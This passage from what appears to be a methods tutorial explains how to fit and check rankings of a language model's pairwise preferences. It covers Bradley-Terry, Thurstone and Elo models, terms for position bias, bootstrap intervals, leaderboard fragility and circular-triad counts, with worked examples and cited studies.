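The effect spreads to other pairs because odds multiply along a chain. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) calculate how large it can be in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. Suppose X beats Z 99% of the time, Z beats Y 2% of the time, and nobody has compared X with Y. The predicted odds of X over Y are 99 × (2/98), or about 2 to 1, which is a chance of 67%. If X's chance against Z were 98.01% instead, its predicted chance against Y would be 50%, and if it were 99.99%, the prediction would be 99.5%. (The paper prints 0.96 in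 one place and 0.95 in another for the last figure, but its formula gives 0.995.) Near the original values, a small change in X's chance against Z changes its predicted chance against Y by more than 20 times as much.

The proof covers any model in which the chance of choosing one option over another is a smooth, symmetric, increasing function of the difference between their scores, running from 0 to 1. Replacing the logistic curve with another of this kind therefore doesn't remove the problem.

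Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model, by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. In each training set, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, the second beat the third at a rate that ranged from 0 to 100% across the sets, and the first never met the third. They then asked the trained model 200 times about the pair it had never seen. Its preference swung from near 0 to near 1 over comparatively small changes in the training data. Some swings occurred where the theory didn't predict them, and they suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may be responsible. The experiment shows that trained models can be this sensitive, but it supports the exact formula less strongly.

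When every pair of items is compared, the direct comparisons between two items constrain the Bradley–Terry estimate of their relative strength. Estimates are most at risk in a sparse design, where the only link between two parts of the list may be a lopsided pair, in which the model almost always chooses the same item. Comparing items of similar strength avoids this, and any pair that matters to the conclusion is worth comparing directly. A prior also helps because it pulls extreme odds back towards even.

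### Fitting to probabilities or to winners

The likelihood accepts fractional wins. If a language model's token probabilities give option *i* a probability *p* of being chosen over option *j*, the researcher can enter *p* wins for *i* and 1 − *p* for *j*. Qian and colleagues call this *soft* fitting. *Hard* fitting enters 1 for the winner of each pair and 0 for the loser. Counts from repeated sampling behave like soft data, since a record of 60 wins to 30 is equivalent to a probability of 2/3 with a weight of 90.

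If the probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, soft and hard fitting give the same order. Qian and colleagues show that changing the temperature then divides every log-strength by the same number. At temperature 0.5, for instance, the distance between A and D doubles from 2.079 to 4.159. Hard fitting is the extreme case, as if the temperature were close to zero. Soft fitting reproduces the win matrix in the four-item example exactly, but hard fitting discards the margins and leaves A, B, C and D with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so the fit has no finite solution without a prior.

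Soft and hard fitting can disagree because real probabilities don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Soft fitting has to reconcile margins that contradict each other, while hard fitting ignores margins. Qian and colleagues use this to explain why hard fitting did better for six of eight single judges, but soft fitting did better for all the judges pooled.

Hard fitting did better for six of the eight judges, but this count overstates the case for it, because for three of the six the rank correlation with human ratings differed by less than 0.01. The gains were larger for Phi-3.5-mini (0.455 with hard fitting against 0.436 with soft), Qwen2.5-7B (0.446 against 0.424) and DeepSeek-LLM-7B (0.361 against 0.332). On the coherence of the summaries, the one quality that the researchers examined closely, judges with more loops in their choices generally gained more from hard fitting. Mistral-7B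 was an exception, as it had many loops but did better with soft fitting.

Both kinds of fit also beat a plain average of each summary's win probabilities for seven of the eight judges, often by a lot. Soft fitting raised the correlation for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.361 to 0.453. The soft fit's gain probably comes from correcting position bias, because Qian and colleagues averaged the two presentation orders before every Bradley–Terry fit and don't describe doing the same for the plain averages. They credit the global ranking structure that the Bradley–Terry model imposes, but that can't explain the soft fit's gain. The judges compared every pair, and in that case soft fitting ranks the items in the same order as their average probabilities.

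Human ratings gave these researchers a standard for deciding which fit was better. A study of a model's own preferences usually has no such standard and aims to describe the model's choices. Soft fitting, or fitting to sampled counts, is the better default there because it keeps the margins. Running the hard fit as well is an easy check. If the ranking differs noticeably between the two fits, the margins are inconsistent with each other and the distances in the soft fit don't mean much.

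### A term for position

Because averaging the two presentation orders makes the distances between items too small, a fit that is meant to show distances should give position its own term:

log-odds of choosing the item shown first = u_first − u_second + β

β is positive if the language model leans towards the first option and negative if it leans towards the second. Sports statisticians use the same term to model home advantage. In the logistic regression it is the intercept, so adding it takes no extra work.

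The table shows what happens without it when β is 2. This bias is strong but realistic. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first option 88% of the time, the rate that fitted Gemma's flips, would have a β of almost exactly 2.

| | True log-odds | A's chance when shown first | A's chance when shown second | Average chance | Log-odds implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 0.693 | 0.937 | 0.213 | 0.575 | 0.30 |
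| **A against D** | 2.079 | 0.983 | 0.520 | 0.752 | 1.11 |

The average still favours A in both rows. This always holds if the bias is equally strong in both orders and the orders have equal weight. But averaging shrinks the distance from A to B to less than half its true size. It shrinks the distance from A to D a little less, which distorts their ratio. D is three times as far from A as B is, but appears 3.7 times as far after averaging.

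Averaging on the log-odds scale avoids this. The chances of 0.937 and 0.213 correspond to log-odds of 2.693 and −1.307, whose average is 0.693, the true value. A fit with a position term does essentially this for all pairs at once, but it needs data from both orders. If A always appears first against B, we can't separate A's strength from the advantage of its position using that pair's record alone.

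A single β assumes that position affects every pair equally, which may be wrong if, for example, position matters more when the options are long. To check, the researcher can use the fitted model to predict how often the choice in each pair should flip when the order is swapped, then compare the predictions with the actual flip rates. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of pair, that kind needs its own position term.

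### A term for leading wording

Wording can push a choice in the same way. Suppose that some prompts hint at one of the options, as in "Many people would pick the second one. Which do you prefer?" The researcher can add a variable, *lead*, that is +1 when the hint favours the item shown first, −1 when it favours the item shown second, and 0 when the prompt is neutral:

log-odds of choosing the item shown first = u_first − u_second + β + γ × lead

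Here γ measures how strongly a hint shifts the language model's choices. If γ is 1 and the odds of choosing A over B are 2 to 1 without a hint, a hint towards A raises them to about 5.4 to 1, and a hint towards B lowers them to about 0.74 to 1.

The fit can separate a hint's effect from an item's strength only if the hints vary. Fang and colleagues distinguish static covariates, which stay with an item in every comparison, from dynamic ones, which change between comparisons. The fit can absorb any static covariate into the item's strength, so if every prompt hints at A, the hint's effect becomes part of A's strength and no later analysis can remove it. Prompts should hint for and against each item about equally often.

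This term covers only wording that favours one side. A neutral instruction such as "think carefully" doesn't lean towards either option, and any constant it added to both log-strengths would cancel out. What it may change is how decisive the choices are. To handle a similar difference between judges, Qian and colleagues divide the difference in log-strengths by a number that the fit estimates separately for each judge:

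log-odds of judge k choosing i over j = (u_i − u_j) / σ_k

A judge with a large σ_k has choice probabilities closer to even, so its answers count for less in the pooled ranking. On the summaries, fitting a separate σ_k for each judge raised the pooled correlation with human ratings from 0.494 to 0.505. The same method would work with a separate σ for each wording, but it makes sense only with at least two wordings. With one, the fit could shrink σ and all the distances together without changing any prediction.

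Third, the wording may change what the language model prefers. If telling it to play a comedian makes it choose puns more often and long stories less often, the shift differs from item to item, and neither γ nor σ can represent it. The researcher then needs a separate set of strengths for each wording.

### Thurstone's model

Thurstone's model replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. The chooser's impressions of an item are normally distributed around the item's average value, and the chooser picks whichever item makes the stronger impression. In the simplest version, impressions of different items are independent and have the same variance. The probability of picking *i* over *j* is then Φ(*d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions.

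The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models make nearly the same predictions in the middle of the scale. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each two times out of three. Both models then place the four items at equal intervals. Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats D in 80 of 90 comparisons, and Thurstone's model predicts 81.2. Telling the models apart would take far more than 90 comparisons.

Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model differ most in their predictions for items that are far apart in the ranking. If seven items are ranked in order and each beats the one below it two times out of three, Bradley–Terry gives the last item one win in 65 against the first, while Thurstone's model gives it about one in 200. A claim about how far the top item is from the bottom one therefore depends partly on which model the researcher chose. Some versions of Thurstone's model also let the noise differ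 between items, so they can describe a language model that is consistent about some items and erratic about others. These versions need more data because they estimate two numbers for every item.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess, and many rankings of language models have used them. The formula for the winning probability is Bradley–Terry's on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and odds of 2 to 1 correspond to about 120 points. The difference is in the fitting. Elo goes through the comparisons one at a time and adjusts the two ratings after each:

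new rating = old rating + k × (result − predicted chance)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the step size *k* is often 32. Fang and colleagues explain that each adjustment is a small step toward a higher Bradley–Terry likelihood, using only the latest comparison.

The final Elo ratings therefore depend on the order of the comparisons. If A and B start level, with *k* at 32, and A wins two of three comparisons, A ends 23 points ahead when its loss comes last and 35 points ahead when its loss comes first. A Bradley–Terry fit puts A 120 points ahead whatever the order. With many more comparisons at the same win rate, the Elo gap would get close to 120 points but keep fluctuating around it, and a larger *k* would make the fluctuations larger.

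In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on human votes between language models' answers. They used 244,978 very unevenly distributed match-ups among 57 models from Chatbot Arena, and a controlled set of 2,858 match-ups among 11 models. They looked for triples in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. Bradley–Terry kept it in 77% of triples in Arena and 57% in the controlled set, against 68% and 53% for Elo. Elo's rankings also depend on the order of the match-ups. The usual remedy is to shuffle the match-ups and average the results, but the rankings were still unstable after more than 1,000 shuffles.

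Elo predicted unseen Arena match-ups better than Bradley–Terry, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.90 against 0.82. Daynauth and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry overestimates models with very lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. This is hard to accept as stated, because the balance condition means that Bradley–Terry predicts exactly the number of wins GPT-4 Turbo had in the match-ups used for fitting. The error is probably in how Bradley–Terry distributes those wins among opponents. On the controlled set, both methods scored 0.87.

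A preference study looks much more like the controlled set, with a fixed list of items and about the same number of comparisons for each. Elo is designed for players who improve or decline, but the preferences of a single version of a language model, asked with fixed settings, should stay the same. The order in which the researcher sent the questions carries no information about those preferences, so a method that ignores the order is the better choice.

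## How certain the fitted ranking is

The strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in the four-item example are estimates. If the researcher asked the model the same 540 questions again, the counts would differ slightly, and so would the fitted strengths. The *standard error* of an estimate is roughly how much it would typically change from one repetition to the next.

For a single pair, the formula is short. If one item won *w* comparisons and the other won *l*, and the responses were independent, then

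standard error of the log-odds = √(1/w + 1/l)

A's 60:30 record against B gives log-odds of 0.693, with a standard error of √(1/60 + 1/30) = 0.224. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.255 to 1.131. These limits correspond to odds of 1.3 to 1 and 3.1 to 1, so the interval excludes even odds (a log-odds of zero).

Fitting all four items together narrows the intervals, because A's and B's results against C and D also help estimate the distance between A and B. The standard error falls from 0.224 to 0.172 for A against B, and from 0.335 to 0.197 for A against D. The fit assumes that one scale describes every pair, and if that is false, the intervals are too narrow.

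It's better to report standard errors for differences than for single strengths. If the software fixes D's log-strength at zero, A's standard error is 0.197 and D has none. If it makes the log-strengths add up to zero, A's standard error is 0.115. The standard error of the difference between A and D is 0.197 under both conventions.

The *bootstrap* gives intervals without a formula. The researcher draws responses at random from the original dataset, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size, so some responses appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher refits the Bradley–Terry model to thousands of such datasets and takes the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. The method fails when one option wins every comparison with another. If A had won all 90 comparisons with B, A would also win every comparison with B in every resampled dataset, and their record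 would appear to have no uncertainty.

### Ten answers to one prompt

The 90 responses about A and B may not be independent. Suppose the researcher sent each of nine prompts ten times, and the model always chose A on six of them and B on the other three. The record is still 60:30, but it contains only nine separate pieces of evidence. The standard error is then √(1/6 + 1/3) = 0.707, and the 95% interval runs from −0.693 to 2.079, which includes zero and means the true odds could be as much as 2 to 1 in favour of B.

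Usually the responses to one prompt are similar but not identical. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction, the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of responses per prompt, and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if they are identical. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With ten identical responses per prompt, the design effect is 10, so the standard error is again 0.224 × √10 ≈ 0.707. For A and B, an ICC of only 0.17 makes the interval include zero.

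To account for this in the bootstrap, the researcher resamples whole prompts, keeping all the responses to each prompt together. In the nine-prompt example, the resampled datasets then vary as much as nine independent comparisons would, instead of 90. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a function for this kind of bootstrap.

The correction can be large or small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for models' scores on tests whose questions come in groups. On DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added only 10%. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a judge model compared research proposals that four models had written for each of 200 sets of papers. Resampling the 200 sets instead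 of the 1,200 pairs of proposals made the intervals for the fitted strengths 11 to 27% wider. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resampled datasets.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues also count a pair shown in both orders as one observation, because counting each order separately would double the apparent sample size.

Sometimes this correction isn't possible. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on French-language chatbot answers. They resampled individual votes, and acknowledge that this doesn't account for people voting more than once. A researcher who queries a model directly can make the correction, because they always know which responses came from the same prompt.

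Sending each prompt more often helps only up to a point. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to random variation in the answers. Extra answers to the same question reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. This is another reason to vary the prompt rather than repeat it.

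Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. At temperature 0, each question's chance of success becomes 0 or 1, which in Miller's example triples the variance from the choice of questions.

### What to resample

The choice of unit determines how far the conclusion extends. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on exam questions from 57 subjects, each asked in 100 prompt versions. Each model had one clear rank when they treated every answer as a separate unit, and the result was similar when they used prompt versions as the units. When they used subjects instead, the ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The scores were the same in all three analyses. The models' order would probably hold for new prompt versions, but it is much less certain for new subjects.

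For a ranking of values based on scenarios, the scenario is usually the right unit to resample, because readers want to know what the model would do in scenarios the researcher didn't write. If several scenarios come from one template, resampling templates may be better. *SameFact* (2026), which tests whether models respond alike to the same safety facts in different interfaces, resampled matched pairs of prompts and then, as a check, the 43 template families they came from.

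With very few units, the bootstrap can produce only a few distinct samples. Drawing with replacement from the four wordings used by Chawla and colleagues, for example, gives only 35 different combinations. Fitting the model once per wording and showing all four rankings is more informative. So is leaving out one wording at a time, as *SameFact* did with its template families.

### When the model sometimes guesses

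More data shrinks random error, but it can't remove a distortion that affects every comparison. One such distortion is uniform guessing. Suppose that with probability *a* the model ignores the content and picks an item at random, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates a separate guessing rate of this kind for each rater. The chance of picking *i* over *j* becomes

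(1 − a) × s_i / (s_i + s_j) + a/2

| | Log-odds without guessing | Log-odds with a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| **A against C** | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| **A against D** | 2.08 | 1.46 |

Guessing doesn't change the order, because it never moves a chance of winning from one side of 50% to the other. But it compresses the distances between items, especially the long ones. With *a* at 0.2, no item can win more than 90% of its comparisons, so true odds of 64 to 1 appear as about 8 to 1.

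Guessing also makes the Bradley–Terry model fit less well. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over D are about 0.55 each and add up to 1.64, but the log-odds of A over D are only 1.46, and no set of strengths can reproduce all four. The language model's preferences are still transitive, so a poor fit doesn't show that the choices contain loops. The misfit is tiny in this example, where the fit predicts about 74 wins in 90 for A against D and the guessing model would average 73. The misfit grows when the items are further apart.

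A higher temperature or a larger σ shrinks all distances in proportion, so the Bradley–Terry model still fits. To estimate *a* separately, the researcher can include some pairs with an obvious answer. A model that picks $10 over $500,000 in 10% of comparisons has an *a* of about 0.2. The researcher should present these pairs in both orders, because a model that picks the first option whenever it ignores the content produces the same averages as one that picks at random, but its errors all favour the first position.

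### Intervals for ranks

A researcher can use the intervals for differences between log-strengths to work out which ranks an item could hold. Item A is clearly above item B if the interval for A's log-strength minus B's lies entirely above zero, and their order is uncertain if the interval contains zero. An item's best possible rank is one plus the number of items clearly above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of items minus the number clearly below it.

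*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes *marginal* rank intervals, which have a 95% chance of being right for one item chosen in advance, from *simultaneous* ones, which have a 95% chance of being right for every item at once. The table shows both for the four-item example, supposing that the responses are so alike within prompts that each pair's 90 responses are worth only nine independent ones. (The intervals divide the 5% error rate equally among the differences tested: three for one item's rank, six for all the ranks.)

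| | Independent responses, simultaneous | Dependent responses, marginal | Dependent responses, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| **B** | 2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| **C** | 3 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| **D** | 4 | 3–4 | 2–4 |

The fitted order is A, B, C, D in every column. In the last one, the only certain ordering is A above D.

A study that publishes a whole ranking, or that looks at the results before deciding which item to write about, needs the simultaneous version. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) suggests reporting each item as certainly in the top *K*, certainly out of it, or unresolved. In the last column, all four items are unresolved for the top two.

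With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically clear. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance and testing whether the difference exceeds it. In a preference study, the rule might be that A ranks above B only if the model would choose A at least 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.2.

### A few votes can change the winner

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the most influential votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest effect and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that the ranking changed. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes replaced the top model, GPT-4-0125-preview, with GPT-4-1106-preview.

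The two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because the fit gave them a very low probability. The top two models were also almost level, and a ranking that treats them as tied is harder to change. Chatbot Arena's own rankings do this by placing one model below another only when their bootstrap intervals don't overlap. Under that rule, changing which models shared first place required removing 29 votes.

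Huang and colleagues searched for and removed the votes that most affected the ranking, so their result doesn't mean that a new sample of voters would change it. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random (about 575), the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. Removing selected votes shows whether a conclusion depends on a few unusual responses, while an interval shows how much the ranking would vary across samples.

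*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversed and added votes. On an Arena dataset of the same size, reversing three votes was enough to change the top model. Across seven datasets, putting a lower-ranked model ahead by more than the uncertainty in both scores took about 13 times as many changes on average. Changing 30 votes at random barely affected the overall order.

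In a complete, balanced design, the check needs no special software, because the order depends only on total wins. A has 212 wins and B has 162. Each reversed A–B response closes the gap by two, so 26 reversals, or 4.8% of the 540 responses, would put B ahead. But if the researcher sent every prompt ten times and got the same answer each time, reversing the answers to three A–B prompts would be enough.

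### Predicting pairs the model hasn't seen

A ranking should also predict choices it wasn't fitted to. The simplest test is to hold out some of the choices, fit the strengths to the rest, and count how often the language model picked the item with the higher fitted strength in the held-out choices.

The researcher should hold out whole pairs, including both orders and every wording. Holding out all the A–D responses, for example, tests whether a single scale fitted to the other five pairs can predict them. The comparisons left in the fit must still link all the items. If only single responses are held out, the fit may include 81 of the 90 responses about A and B, which makes the other nine easy to predict even if no single scale connects the items.

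A model's accuracy on the data used to fit it is a poor substitute for its accuracy on new votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues added measures of length and language to a Bradley–Terry model that already included formatting, its accuracy on the fitting data rose from 63.5% to 64.2%, but they note that this doesn't measure performance on new votes.

The accuracy should also be compared with the highest accuracy achievable. In the four-item example, someone who knew every true probability and always predicted the likelier winner would be right in 404 of 540 cases, or 74.8%. A score of 70% might therefore be close to the best possible for a model with mild preferences but poor for one with strong preferences. The average log-likelihood of the held-out choices is a useful second measure because it also penalises probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. Either measure can be used to compare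 a single scale with a more complicated model, and Chawla and colleagues report that several orderings predict models' choices better than one.

### A ranking of 3,302 values

One attempt to rank thousands of values used data collected for another purpose. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in the written principles that AI companies use to train their models. They took over 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values, along with versions of the request that leaned towards one value or the other.

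Twelve models answered the requests. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, using a rubric Claude 4 Opus had written for that request. The researchers then selected 43,960 scenarios on which the models disagreed strongly.

In an interim note on the web forum LessWrong, a researcher who signs as Tim treated each of these scenarios as a contest between its two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model for each language model. In one scenario, a volunteer on a police case asks how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive, and the wording favours "legal justice" over "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical details, and its answer scored 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. Because the wording of many requests favours one value, the fit includes a bias term for wording, which has the same purpose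 as γ in the earlier model of leading prompts.

The exact rank of a typical value means very little, because there are too few comparisons for so many values. The 43,960 scenarios give each value about 27 comparisons on average and cover less than 1% of the 5.4 million possible pairs. Even if all 27 comparisons were independent and evenly matched, a value's log-strength would have a standard error of about 0.39. For GPT-4.1-mini, the 6th and 568th values are only 1.73 apart in log-strength, so a range of one standard error either side of a typical value probably covers hundreds of places.

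Tim tested the rankings on 50 random splits, each time fitting the strengths to 90% of the questions and predicting the rest.

| Model | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| **Grok-4** | 88.1% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 85.6% |
| **GPT-4o** | 63.9% |
| **o3** | 62.6% |
| **o4-mini** | 62.4% |

Accuracy was above the 50% expected from chance for all the models. But the splits divided questions rather than pairs of values, so one version of a trade-off could be in the fitting data and another in the test data, which may have raised the accuracy. Some contests may also have been easy to predict, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking has values such as "moral disregard" and "manipulation" near the bottom. A low score, such as o4-mini's, could reflect weak preferences or priorities that depend on the situation.

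In a second test, Tim used Petri to check whether the rankings held in longer conversations. Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI agent talks to a model over several turns and a grader scores the transcript. Tim ran the test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-4, four models whose rankings had predicted their answers to held-out questions well. The test covered 20 pairs of values, with four conversations for each pair, and the grader rated how much the model showed each value on a scale from 1 to 10.

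For each of the four models, the value with the higher Bradley–Terry strength tended to get the higher score, though the match was weaker for GPT-4.1-mini, whose strengths were closer together. GPT-4.1-mini favoured "dramatic craft" over "narrative restraint" by 1.73, or odds of about 6 to 1, while Grok-4 did so by 7.10, or about 1,200 to 1. The strengths also predicted differences between models, but only for some pairs.

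This is encouraging evidence that large distances carry over to conversations, but it doesn't test the whole ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 selected the pairs from those where the fit predicted strong preferences and clear differences between models, so the sample included hardly any close pairs. The four conversations about each pair are also repeats of one case, so there are at most 20 independent cases per model.

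The rankings failed a third test. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, expecting fewer refusals. The refusal rate didn't fall for any of the four models, except for Grok-4 on one set of questions (p = 0.02), a result Tim says could be noise. He suggests that training may have given the models something like firm rules about refusing, which override their other values.

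Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and its mini version, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Newer models have since superseded all twelve, and the accuracies and rankings apply only to the versions tested.

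## Counting circular choices

The Bradley–Terry model will rank almost any set of choices, including circular ones. To check whether the choices form an order, a researcher can count the loops in the win matrix.

The winner of each pair is the item the language model picked more often. Three items A, B and C form a *circular triad* if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When every pair has a winner, any longer loop includes three items that form a circular triad, so if the count of triads is zero, the majority choices fit a single order exactly.

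There is no need to check the triads one at a time. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the standard formula:

T = C(n,3) − sum over all items of C(s,2)

Here *T* is the number of circular triads, *n* is the number of items, and *s* is how many other items a given item beats. C(n,3) = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 is the total number of triads, and C(s,2) = s(s−1)/2. The formula works because every non-circular triad has exactly one item that beats the other two, and a circular triad has none. An item that beats *s* others beats both other items in C(s,2) triads, so the sum counts the non-circular triads.

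In the four-item example, A beats three items, B two, C one and D none. The sum is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4, which accounts for all four triads, so *T* is 0.

### One reversed pair

Suppose the language model had picked D over A in 60 of their 90 comparisons instead of 10, with everything else unchanged.

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Total wins | Items beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60 | 72 | 30 | 162 | 2 |
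| **B** | 30 | – | 60 | 72 | 162 | 2 |
| **C** | 18 | 30 | – | 60 | 108 | 1 |
| **D** | 60 | 18 | 30 | – | 108 | 1 |

The sum is now 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so *T* is 4 − 2 = 2. In one cycle, A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. In the other, A beats C, C beats D and D beats A.

Loops are most numerous when all the items beat about the same number of others. The largest possible count is

- n(n² − 1)/24 if *n* is odd
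- n(n² − 4)/24 if *n* is even

For four items this is 4 × 12/24 = 2, so the altered choices are as circular as four items can be. Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistency*, or zeta, compares the count with this maximum:

zeta = 1 − T / T_max

Reversing a single pair has taken zeta from 1 to 0, but on a longer list the same change would barely change it. If we start from a strict order and reverse one pair, we create one circular triad for each item that ranks between the two. Reversing the first and last of 50 items therefore creates 48 circular triads out of a possible 5,200, and zeta is still 0.991. Reversing two neighbours creates none, because they just swap places in the order.

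Listing the circular triads, as well as counting them, shows which pairs they share. Both triads in the example contain A and D, so that pair is the first place to look for a parsing error, a strong position bias or ambiguous wording. If new answers to the A–D question put A ahead, neither triad is circular any longer.

### The ranking that comes out anyway

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the altered matrix gives finite strengths and no error message. Every pair was compared 90 times, so the fitted strengths depend only on total wins. A and B have equal totals, as do C and D. If *p* is the predicted chance that A beats C or D, A's predicted wins are 45 against B and 90*p* against each of C and D. Setting 45 + 180*p* equal to A's actual total of 162 gives *p* = 0.65, so A and B are each 0.65/0.35 = 1.857 times as strong as C and D.

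The fitted ranking puts A above D, although the language model chose D over A two times out of three. Comparing the fitted predictions with the observed counts reveals this mismatch.

| Pair | Wins for the first item | Predicted wins | Contribution to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A–B** | 60 | 45 | 10.0 |
| **A–C** | 72 | 58.5 | 8.9 |
| **A–D** | 30 | 58.5 | 39.7 |
| **B–C** | 60 | 58.5 | 0.1 |
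| **B–D** | 72 | 58.5 | 8.9 |
| **C–D** | 60 | 45 | 10.0 |

Each pair contributes the squared difference between its observed and predicted wins, divided by 90*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance for that pair. The total is about 77.6, compared with 0 for the original matrix. With six pairs and three free strengths, the fit has 3 degrees of freedom. If one scale had produced the choices, the total would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time.

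The test assumes independent responses. If responses to the same prompt are so alike that the 90 for each pair carry only as much information as nine independent ones, the total shrinks by a factor of ten to 7.76, just under the threshold. The same loops would then be weak evidence against a single scale.

Zeta and the chi-squared total can disagree because zeta ignores margins. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 46 to 44. Zeta is 0, the lowest possible value, but the fit makes all three items equally strong, and the chi-squared total is only 0.13 on 1 degree of freedom. A chooser that is indifferent between the three items would often produce such a loop. Zeta can also be high when the fit is poor, since uniform guessing distorts the fit without creating loops in the underlying preferences. Reporting both takes little extra work. Deciding whether a loop is more than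 noise requires a definition of transitivity for choice probabilities as well as for majorities.

### What a random chooser scores

Three items form three pairs, and each pair has two possible winners, so a triad has eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight are circular. If every choice is a fair coin flip, 25% of triads will be circular on average and 75% will be transitive. A study that reports 75% transitive triads has therefore found no more transitivity than random choices would produce on average.

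On a long list, even the most circular set of choices has only slightly more than 25% circular triads, so the share of transitive triads ranges from about 75% to 100%. For 50 items, a share of 90% means a zeta of only about 0.62.

| Items | Triads | Most circular triads possible | Average zeta from coin flips | Chance that coin flips give a perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 75% |
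| **4** | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| **5** | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 12% |
| **10** | 120 | 40 | 0.25 | 1 in 10 million |
| **50** | 19,600 | 5,200 | 0.06 | practically zero |

With four items, a zeta of 1 is weak evidence of an order, because more than a third of random choosers would get that score. The original example is convincing mainly because of its margins, such as 80 to 10 for A over D. With ten items, random choosers would almost never get a zeta of 1.

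### Zeta, the raw rate and missing pairs

The raw rate, *r*, is the number of circular triads divided by the number of triads. The two measures differ because zeta divides by the largest possible number of circular triads instead. Pokharel and colleagues write the relationship as

zeta = 1 − r × C(n,3) / T_max

The last factor depends only on the number of items. It is 4(n − 2)/(n + 1) for odd *n* and 4(n − 1)/(n + 2) for even *n*. It approaches 4 as *n* grows, so zeta is about 1 − 4*r* for long lists. A rate of 5% gives a zeta of 0.85 with ten items, 0.81 with 50 and 0.80 with 500. Comparing raw rates avoids this effect when two studies used lists of different lengths.

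The formula for *r* in *Can LLMs Rank?* contains a misprint. It divides by C(n,2), the number of pairs, but the text correctly describes the rate as the fraction of all triplets, so the denominator must be C(n,3). For 50 items, dividing by 1,225 pairs instead of 19,600 triplets makes the rate 16 times too large, and a random chooser would score about 400%.

The shortcut for *T* fails if the researcher asked about only some of the pairs, because an item may have few wins just from having few comparisons. Pokharel and colleagues instead estimate *r* in the formula for zeta as the share of complete triads (those with all three pairs in the data) that are circular. If each pair has a 40% chance of being in the data, about 6.4% of triads are complete (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or about 260 of the 4,060 triads for 30 items.

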